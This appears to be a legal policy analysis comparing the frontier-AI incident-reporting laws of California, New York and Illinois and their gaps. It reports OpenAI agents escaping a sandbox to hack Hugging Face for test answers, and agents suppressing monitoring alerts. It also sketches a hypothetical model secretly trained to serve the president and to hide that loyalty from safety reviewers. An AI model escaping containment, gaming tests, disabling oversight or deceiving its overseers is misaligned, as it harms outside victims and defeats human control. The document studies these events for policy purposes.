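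New York's law is the only one of the three under which an office could widen the reporting duty without new legislation. Under its rulemaking clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026), the office may adopt rules "as needed" and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could try to require reports of stolen weights even when nobody has been hurt. A developer would probably reply that the legislature chose its four categories deliberately and that an office can't add a fifth. The clause's examples are also fairly modest, such as follow-up information after an incident.

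### Deadlines and recipients

California requires a frontier developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York allows 72 hours. New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline in New York or Illinois simply by keeping its internal investigation open. California's law doesn't explain when a company has "discovered" an incident, which leaves more room for delay.

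The report can be brief. On California's form, a developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to attach the model's logs or its own investigation. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

A separate emergency rule gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. They must tell an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, so a company could reasonably call the FBI instead of a state agency. In California and New York the ordinary duty to report is "subject to" this emergency rule, so a company might argue that its call to the FBI replaced its report to the state. Illinois's law doesn't contain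 those words, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the emergency notice there as separate from the 72-hour report. If the company's argument succeeded and the federal executive were complicit, the state might never hear of the most urgent incidents.

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires each incident report to be sent to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, and both must review it.

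The second copy in Illinois is useful because it goes directly to the attorney general, the only official in each of the three states who can sue for penalties. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A California governor who wanted to protect a developer could pressure the emergency office to hold back a report, and the attorney general might not learn of it. New York's office only has to "consider" passing reports to the attorney general.

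Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. The offices must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review public ones. A company whose systems an AI model has attacked, or a researcher who has noticed something odd, can therefore alert the state without relying on the developer's honesty.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
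| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
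| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Registration | No | Every two years, with a share of the office's costs | Every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
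| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| General rulemaking clause | No | Yes | No |
| Express power to investigate developers | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Where the state may send incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
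| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state still gets a copy | Possibly the whole act |

### Penalties, staff and investigations

The fines are small for these companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. The publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit, and what it revealed in court, would probably hurt a company more than the fine. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, so people harmed by an incident can't sue under those acts if the attorney general doesn't pursue the case.

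All three laws require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, hide an incident and owe nothing under these penalty clauses.

None of the laws gives the receiving office an express power to inspect a developer, demand its records or question its staff. State attorneys general usually have subpoena powers under other laws, which they could use to follow up on a report. But an official would first need some reason to suspect a violation, and a short statement from the developer may not provide one.

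New York and Illinois do provide for staff. Large frontier developers must register before operating a frontier model in either state, and each pays a share of the cost of administering the law. Company funding makes the office's budget harder to cut when state money is tight, although the state still decides how many people to hire. Registration also gives officials a list of the developers that should file reports and the names of people to contact. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

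New York was still assembling its oversight team in late 2026. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment. The governor also said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, which would require a broad reading of a rulemaking clause that mainly concerns information. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in November Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit and the Department of Financial Services opened registration.

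### How the three texts converged

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to have safety measures in place before training began. It would also have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

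Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and a state working group then stressed transparency and whistleblower protection in its report. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the shutdown and audit requirements and replaced fines tied to computing costs with a flat maximum. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener softened SB 53 further after technology lobbyists complained that early drafts were too restrictive.

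New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original version covered companies that spent at least $100 million on computing power and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes this ban as a way to make companies act on their own test results, and names the trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents.

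The industry spent heavily while the bill waited for the governor's signature. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like this one. Leading the Future, a political action committee, campaigned over the bill for three months. It had more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The San Francisco Public Press says the committee donated to Governor Hochul's reelection campaign and publicly attacked one of the bill's authors.

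A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterward. In December Hochul proposed replacing the bill's original text with a near copy of SB 53, according to people who had seen the proposal and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators received it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a veto then looked likely. They eventually won some provisions that go beyond California's, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The final text goes further than SB 53 with its 72-hour deadline, its dedicated office and that office's rulemaking power, but it drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Hochul signed the original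 bill on December 19 and the replacement on March 27, 2026.

The evidence that the donations led to the rewrite is mixed. Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her proposal also went further than the local industry had asked. The lobbying group Tech:NYC preferred some of RAISE's language to California's, according to sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California's law because it gave companies clearer expectations across state lines.

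Companies' interest in uniform rules also helped the Illinois law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes an OpenAI representative telling senators that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

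The shared text makes it harder to complain that state laws form a costly patchwork, because a company can use nearly the same framework and incident form everywhere. But the similarity is a drawback for checking a complicit executive, because New York's original bill would have added a different kind of protection and its replacement mostly repeats California's law.

### When a federal standard can replace a state report

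Each law has a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer comply by meeting an approved federal standard. The clause is meant to avoid duplicate paperwork, but if the federal recipient is complicit with the developer, the duplicate report to the state is the one that matters.

California's clause lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal standard must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to provide for any report to California. A developer that declares that it intends to use a designated standard satisfies the state's incident-reporting section by complying with that standard.

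Suppose California has approved such a standard and a developer reports a serious incident to a federal agency that suppresses the report. California gets no copy. The state office must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, but those conditions concern what the standard requires of developers, not whether federal officials read the reports. The standard could still qualify if it remained in force while the agency ignored every report.

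California has two protections against this. First, its office "may" approve a federal standard but doesn't have to, and declining would be sensible if it distrusted the agency. Second, the clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to send the internal-use summary, which comes under a different section of the act. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

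New York's clause is nearly the same as California's, but it also requires a developer that relies on a federal standard to send the state copies of its federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". New York would therefore have a report on the same day as the federal agency, even if the agency later buried it. These copies make New York's law safer than California's, since the requirement to withdraw approval is the same in both.

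The copy rule also has a weakness, because it covers only reports that the federal standard requires. If federal officials told a developer that an event didn't count as an incident, the developer might not report it to either the federal government or New York. New York would have to learn of the event from someone else before it could argue that the written standard did require a report. Failure to meet a designated standard violates state law in all three states.

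Illinois's clause could remove the most state requirements. The state's agency "shall" designate federal standards that meet the conditions, so the agency has less freedom to refuse. A developer that follows a designated standard counts as compliant with "this Act", which could cover the internal-use summaries and published framework as well as incident reports. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as excusing a developer only from the state duties that the federal rules match. Under either reading, the state gets no copy of the reports a developer files under the federal standard.

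Illinois has stricter conditions for approval. The federal standard must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's and address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. No current federal statute comes close to meeting these conditions. But all three clauses accept guidance documents, which a federal agency can often issue without a new act of Congress. An executive that wanted to draw reports away from the states could publish guidance that copied their rules, then do nothing with the reports. Illinois officials could reject the guidance only by finding a flaw in it.

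A separate 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would have deferred more to federal arrangements than SB 315 does, by treating some agreements between a developer and a federal agency as compliance with part of the bill's safety rules. Under SB 315, the state at least compares written standards before it defers to them.

New York's copy rule also gives California and Illinois some protection. The leading developers offer the same models across the country, so a company that switched to federal reporting would still have to send New York a copy for any model operating there. California and Illinois would see that copy only if New York were willing to share it.

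### Confidentiality and sharing between governments

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

The public gets a yearly summary at best. California's office must produce its first by January 1, 2027, New York's by January 1, 2028, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. The summaries go to the governor and the legislature and contain anonymized totals, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without identifying the developer. A lawsuit by the attorney general could reveal more facts, since court filings are normally public.

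The rules on sharing reports matter more for checking the federal executive. California's emergency office and attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois's rule is almost identical. Neither list of recipients mentions other states. The omission isn't an outright ban, but because of it a cautious government lawyer would probably advise against sending a confidential report to another state.

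Internal-use summaries are under tighter control. The lists in California and Illinois cover incident reports but not the summaries, which only staff with a "specific need to know" may see. An official who reads in a summary that a company's unreleased model could be dangerous has no clear legal permission to tell the legislature, even though the summary may be the only document any government outside Washington has about the model.

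New York's sharing rule is broader. Its office may, at its discretion, send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include another state's attorney general, a committee of Congress or a foreign regulator. The office may consider trade secrets and national security when deciding, but doesn't have to. New York's records exemption might not protect a report sent to another state, because that state's law would govern the copy in its files. The office might therefore withhold a report until the recipient could promise to keep it secret.

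Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that state financial regulators already share as a secure channel for confidential AI reports. New York's office is part of a financial regulator, so this would be easier for it than for California's emergency managers. If the proposal worked, states without an AI reporting law could receive New York's reports, though New York would still decide what to send.

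All three laws also permit officials to share reports with the federal government. If the executive branch were complicit, sharing a report could warn those involved that a state was investigating. None of the laws requires this sharing, so officials who suspected a problem could keep the report to themselves.

### What the Illinois audits add

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. California's SB 1047 contained a similar requirement,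 which the state dropped after the veto.

Under self-reporting, the state sees only what a developer chooses to write down, but an auditor can compare that with the company's internal records. The act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, the auditor can look for evidence that it did. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and assess whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority.

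The auditor checks compliance only with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor would still examine the company's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, since the framework has to describe them, and might find an incident the company had failed to report. But the act doesn't require the auditor to search for unreported incidents or to notify the state if it finds one.

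The audit is a more direct test of internal-use summaries. An auditor can check whether the company assessed the risks of its unreleased models as it promised in its framework, and whether the state received a summary of each assessment. No other provision in the three laws gives an outsider regular access to those records.

The developer keeps considerable control over the audit. It selects and pays the auditor, and can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes or making copies. It must publish the report and send it to the agency and the attorney general within 30 days, but it may redact both versions. Even if officials request access, the act guarantees them only a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

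The industry group TechNet also objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed to a different limit in an interview with Dougherty. He said the audit checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wants outside experts to evaluate the models' risks and help judge when they are ready for release.

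## The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Its researchers had turned off safeguards used in its public products and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days.

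Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

### Whether the law required a report

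SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, so only California could have required a report.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the event with the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, because they require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category, deception, applies only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and thereby showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

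Whether the agents deceived OpenAI is debatable. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But they may simply have used every means they could find to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

The exception for tests probably didn't apply. It covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. An episode from April comes closer to fitting the exception: an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed system and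 sent out a message because a researcher had dared it to. But KQED reports that the model went further than the researcher had asked, and the exception might not cover the extra steps.

Arnold and Llerena consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm is far from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. It can reasonably be argued that the breach did meet the condition, because the statutes list a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escape from a developer's control, among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both on a much smaller scale. The definition doesn't specify how much closer to a catastrophe an event must come before the increase in risk is "material".

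California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold". A court could still disagree, but a developer with a similar incident can now point to that statement as a reason not to report.

A later disclosure fits the deception category better than the breach does. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is close to what the legislature described, although OpenAI could argue that it didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

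The definition is also circular, which Arnold and Llerena criticize. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows a greater danger to the public, until they have the facts that a report is supposed to provide. A report that met only California's minimum, a date and a short statement of what happened, would have contained few of those facts. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, how long it took to detect and stop the attack, and when it planned to restart testing.

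If the same breach had happened in February 2027, with all three laws in force, OpenAI would have owed reports under all of them or none, because they define a reportable event the same way. New York's 72-hour deadline and the second copy that Illinois sends to its attorney general apply only after an event has met that definition. A flaw in the shared wording therefore affects all three laws, and sending reports to more states can't fix it.

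### What OpenAI's disclosure shows about other incidents

The public still found out because OpenAI announced its role, though it had no clear legal duty to do so. It named one of the models and described in general terms what had happened, which was more than California's form would have required. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The gap in the definition would matter much less if developers always disclosed incidents voluntarily.

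But Hugging Face had the evidence on its own servers and had already told the public about the attack, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent. The day before its announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that incident also reached another company's systems. Neither disclosure is good evidence of what a developer will do when a model misbehaves entirely inside the company, or when a thief copies a model's weights and nobody outside notices.

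OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring is better evidence in its favor, because the behavior was internal, but California was already investigating the company by then. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number alone doesn't show how many of these events were serious, since "loss of control" could mean anything from a brief lapse to another attack on an outside company. But it suggests that the incidents the public knew about in July were a small part of the total.

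Other developers had incidents too. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had had no incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofit groups filed in November against five developers, cites press reports that several companies went on to investigate dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include OpenAI agents gaining access to an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are trying to win a lawsuit, and the larger totals probably include many minor events. But most of their examples involve an outside victim,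 as the Hugging Face breach did, which may be why the public heard about them.

A company that discloses incidents voluntarily can stop as easily as it can withdraw other safety promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates the safety practices of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers.

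### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate the breach without an incident report. He announced a formal investigation in September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

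The caption of the complaint cites two laws, both much older than SB 53, but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers or disturbs a whole community. On this theory, OpenAI's testing threatens anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and the public should not have to pay for protection against it.

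These laws have an advantage over SB 53 because neither requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The state is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and impose civil penalties. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous, Boone reports.

The deception claim may be easier to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its internal records. The nuisance claim is less conventional, though California has used nuisance law against dangerous products before. In 2017, an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that former makers of lead paint must pay to deal with it in older homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing the danger. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway. But the lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the harm in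 the OpenAI case is a risk of future attacks.

Some independent evidence supports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that while at the company she had studied what would happen when models became able to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. Knowledge of the general risk doesn't prove that OpenAI should have expected this attack, and the court will have to decide what precautions were reasonable.

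The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to get information from an unwilling company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed its investigation. If the accusation is true, even a state with subpoena power, a large legal staff and a widely reported incident to ask about couldn't get a full list of incidents in the first months. The lawsuit may help because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over evidence, but that can take a long time.

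OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The nonprofits' suit, filed four days before the state's, gives some support to the objection about being singled out, since it accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI under the same Unfair Competition Law. But other companies' failures wouldn't excuse misleading statements by OpenAI.

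The state's case is at an early stage, and no court has tested its allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta used a November 22 newsletter to repeat the charge that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety.

California acted without waiting for Washington, an encouraging sign that states can check the national executive. It investigated one of its own most valuable companies and took it to court within four months of the disclosure. But the attorney general knew about the breach because two companies had announced it. If no company announces an incident, the state would have to learn of it through a reporting law.

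### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, and in September legislators from three states also asked for fixes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the breach that he still considered the law strong but that the work wasn't finished because AI was changing so quickly.

A company may have a reason to request a stricter duty to report on itself. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI had just experienced this, and a stronger law would force its competitors to disclose their incidents too.

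Arnold and Llerena would change the reporting triggers so that theft of a model or loss of control over it is reportable even if nobody has been hurt, and no report depends on proof of deception. They would have developers report events likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify, but so would many smaller events. If each developer had dozens to report, an office with a few employees could struggle to find the important ones.

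Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to keep reporting manageable. A developer could send a bare notice while still dealing with an incident and a full account afterward. Less urgent events could go into a periodic report, which would also cover the models a company uses only internally. States could keep heavier disclosure requirements for a narrower class of serious events. Companies could also combine and anonymize some reports so that they aren't punished for finding problems. This might make the reports more candid, but it would weaken them as a check, because an attorney general can't investigate an unidentified company.

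A better trigger would not be enough if reports stayed as short as they are now. Arnold and Llerena therefore want state agencies to have narrow rulemaking power to adjust what a report must contain, and investigative powers for questions nobody anticipated. California's difficulty with its subpoenas is a reason to draft those investigative powers carefully. A law could, for example, require a developer to keep the logs of an incident and let the state's experts examine them, with a short deadline for any objection in court.

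Internal-use summaries need a similar fix. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the underlying risk assessments, so that a developer couldn't shorten its summary by assessing risks less carefully. They also criticize the limits on sharing the summaries, which may contain the best warning of deceptive behavior that hasn't yet caused a reportable incident.

None of these changes had become law by early December 2026. California's legislature must pass most bills by August 31 in an even-numbered year, so an appeal in September came too late for its 2026 session. New York's office could try to act sooner by making rules once the law takes effect in January.

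### Who would read the reports

Wider reporting would also require people who can understand the reports. To judge the Hugging Face breach, an official would have to know whether it happened because the sandbox was badly built, which is a failure at one company, or because the models were unusually capable, which should concern every company. The controls are also hard to assess. According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. A reviewer would have to decide whether such a monitor was likely to notice an escape.

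State offices are currently poorly equipped to do this. California sends its reports to an emergency management agency that mainly responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and New York's new office is still hiring its team. Arnold and Llerena recommend more staff and some reliance on outside auditors, who could do the detailed fact-finding after an incident. They also credit academics, skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors with publicly asking many of the best questions about the breach. A confidential report would not get this free review. States could partly make up for this by publishing reports with the dangerous details removed, or by hiring a few of those experts under secrecy agreements.

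Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. They want states to be freer to pass information to federal officials, but that would not help if the federal executive were complicit.

Foreign governments could be another source of expertise. The European Union's AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, but a US state would probably have to go through the federal government, since the EU normally makes such agreements with national governments. Arnold and Llerena describe Britain's AI Security Institute as a trusted source of knowledge about what models can do. New York's broader sharing rule could let its office ask the institute for a technical opinion without going through a federal agency, provided the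 institute were willing to risk annoying federal officials.

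## A hypothetical case: a federal executive and a developer conceal a system together

The following case is invented. In the spring of 2027, a large frontier developer in California finishes a model that it doesn't plan to sell. Under a contract, it gives the president's office exclusive use of the model. The developer has trained the model to favor that office's interests, so the model identifies officials who are likely to object to an order, plans ways to weaken the president's critics and plays down legal problems in its advice. The developer hopes for lenient treatment and more federal business. Both sides want to keep the model secret, and so far it has injured nobody.

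This is a modest version of the presidential power grab that Forethought described. By that spring all three state laws are in force, although Illinois doesn't require published frameworks until 2028.

### Whether the model is a catastrophic risk

The model probably poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm that hasn't happened yet, but the harm has to be mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Damage to elections or to the independence of the civil service doesn't count, so a president could use the model to stay in office unlawfully without creating a catastrophic risk under the definition.

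Even if the developer foresaw deadly violence, that violence would also have to involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that had escaped control. The model in this case does what its developer and user want, and the danger is that a few people control it very well. Legislators were mostly worried about models that escape human control or help terrorists.

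The California Legislature also excluded any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* contain the same exclusion. Presumably this means a developer does not have to report to a state just because the military has used its model in a war.

The word "lawful" limits the exclusion. If the president's staff used the model to break into an opponent's email, the exclusion would not apply. But the developer is the first to judge what is lawful, and the president's lawyers could write a secret opinion approving the project. After the September 11 attacks, Justice Department lawyers secretly approved waterboarding and warrantless surveillance, and the department later withdrew some of those opinions. A developer with such an opinion could say it left the risk out in good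 faith.

The exclusion covers the government's activity but not the developer's. If thieves could steal the model from the developer's servers and use it for a deadly attack, the state laws would still apply, because that risk would come from how the developer stores the model.

### Whether anything counts as an incident

No category of critical safety incident fits the case as described. The president's office has permission to use the model, nobody has died or been injured, and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

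The last point is less clear if the chief executive hid the project from the company's own safety team. If a few engineers trained the model to conceal its loyalty, and it did so when the safety team examined it, the model would have deceived some of the developer's staff. The company's lawyers would argue that a developer can't be the victim of a deception its own chief executive ordered. They could add that the deception didn't increase any catastrophic risk, since political loyalty isn't one.

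### The duty to publish a transparency report

Giving the model to the president's office creates a duty that internal use would not. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, whether or not the public can get it. On an ordinary reading, the president's office is a third party, so the developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it hands over the model. The report could truthfully describe the intended use as just "analysis for a government customer", but the public would still learn that the model existed, and journalists could ask who the customer was.

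The developer could try to avoid this duty. It could call the arrangement a trial, because the definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. It could build the model from one already on the market and claim that the changes weren't substantial. Or it could have its own staff run the model and send only the answers to the president's office, then describe this as internal use. A court might reject any of these arguments, but only if someone knew enough about the arrangement to sue.

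The right to redact for national security would be of limited use to the conspirators, because even a fully redacted document would draw attention to the model. Under SB 53 and New York's law, a developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. Neither law's redaction clause excuses the developer from publishing the document.

California's exception for federal contracts would help them more. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A contract that forbids the developer to disclose that a model exists appears to conflict directly with the duty to publish a report about that model, so the two parties could write their own exemption. The exception covers the whole act, so they might also try to use it to avoid the act's protections for employees.

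A court would have grounds to read the exception narrowly. The act requires judges to interpret it liberally to further its purposes, and the word "strictly" suggests that a vague confidentiality clause wouldn't be enough. An agreement with the president's campaign wouldn't qualify either, because a campaign is not a federal entity. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state that it is relying on the exception, so the question might never reach a judge.

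Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* exempts only academic research at the state's colleges and Empire AI, a state research program, so a secrecy clause in a federal contract would not by itself free a developer from New York's duties. The developer could still avoid them by keeping the model out of New York. The law covers only models with some link to the state, so a model trained in California and used in Washington could fall outside it.

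### Summaries, frameworks and false statements

If the developer tested the model itself, or ran it on the president's behalf, it would have to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that internal use. The redaction clause doesn't cover these summaries, because the developer sends them confidentially instead of publishing them. But a summary could fully describe the model's knowledge of biological weapons and its hacking skills without mentioning whose interests the model favors.

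The published framework would reveal little more, since the company doesn't have to list unreleased models or name customers in it. The framework would be more useful if it included a voluntary promise to test every model for hidden loyalties, or to get board approval before giving one customer exclusive access. Breaking such a promise would violate state law.

SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban covers press releases and interviews as well as official documents. If the company announced that it put every model through its framework's risk review, but had skipped the review for the president's model, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives New York's attorney general the same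 power.

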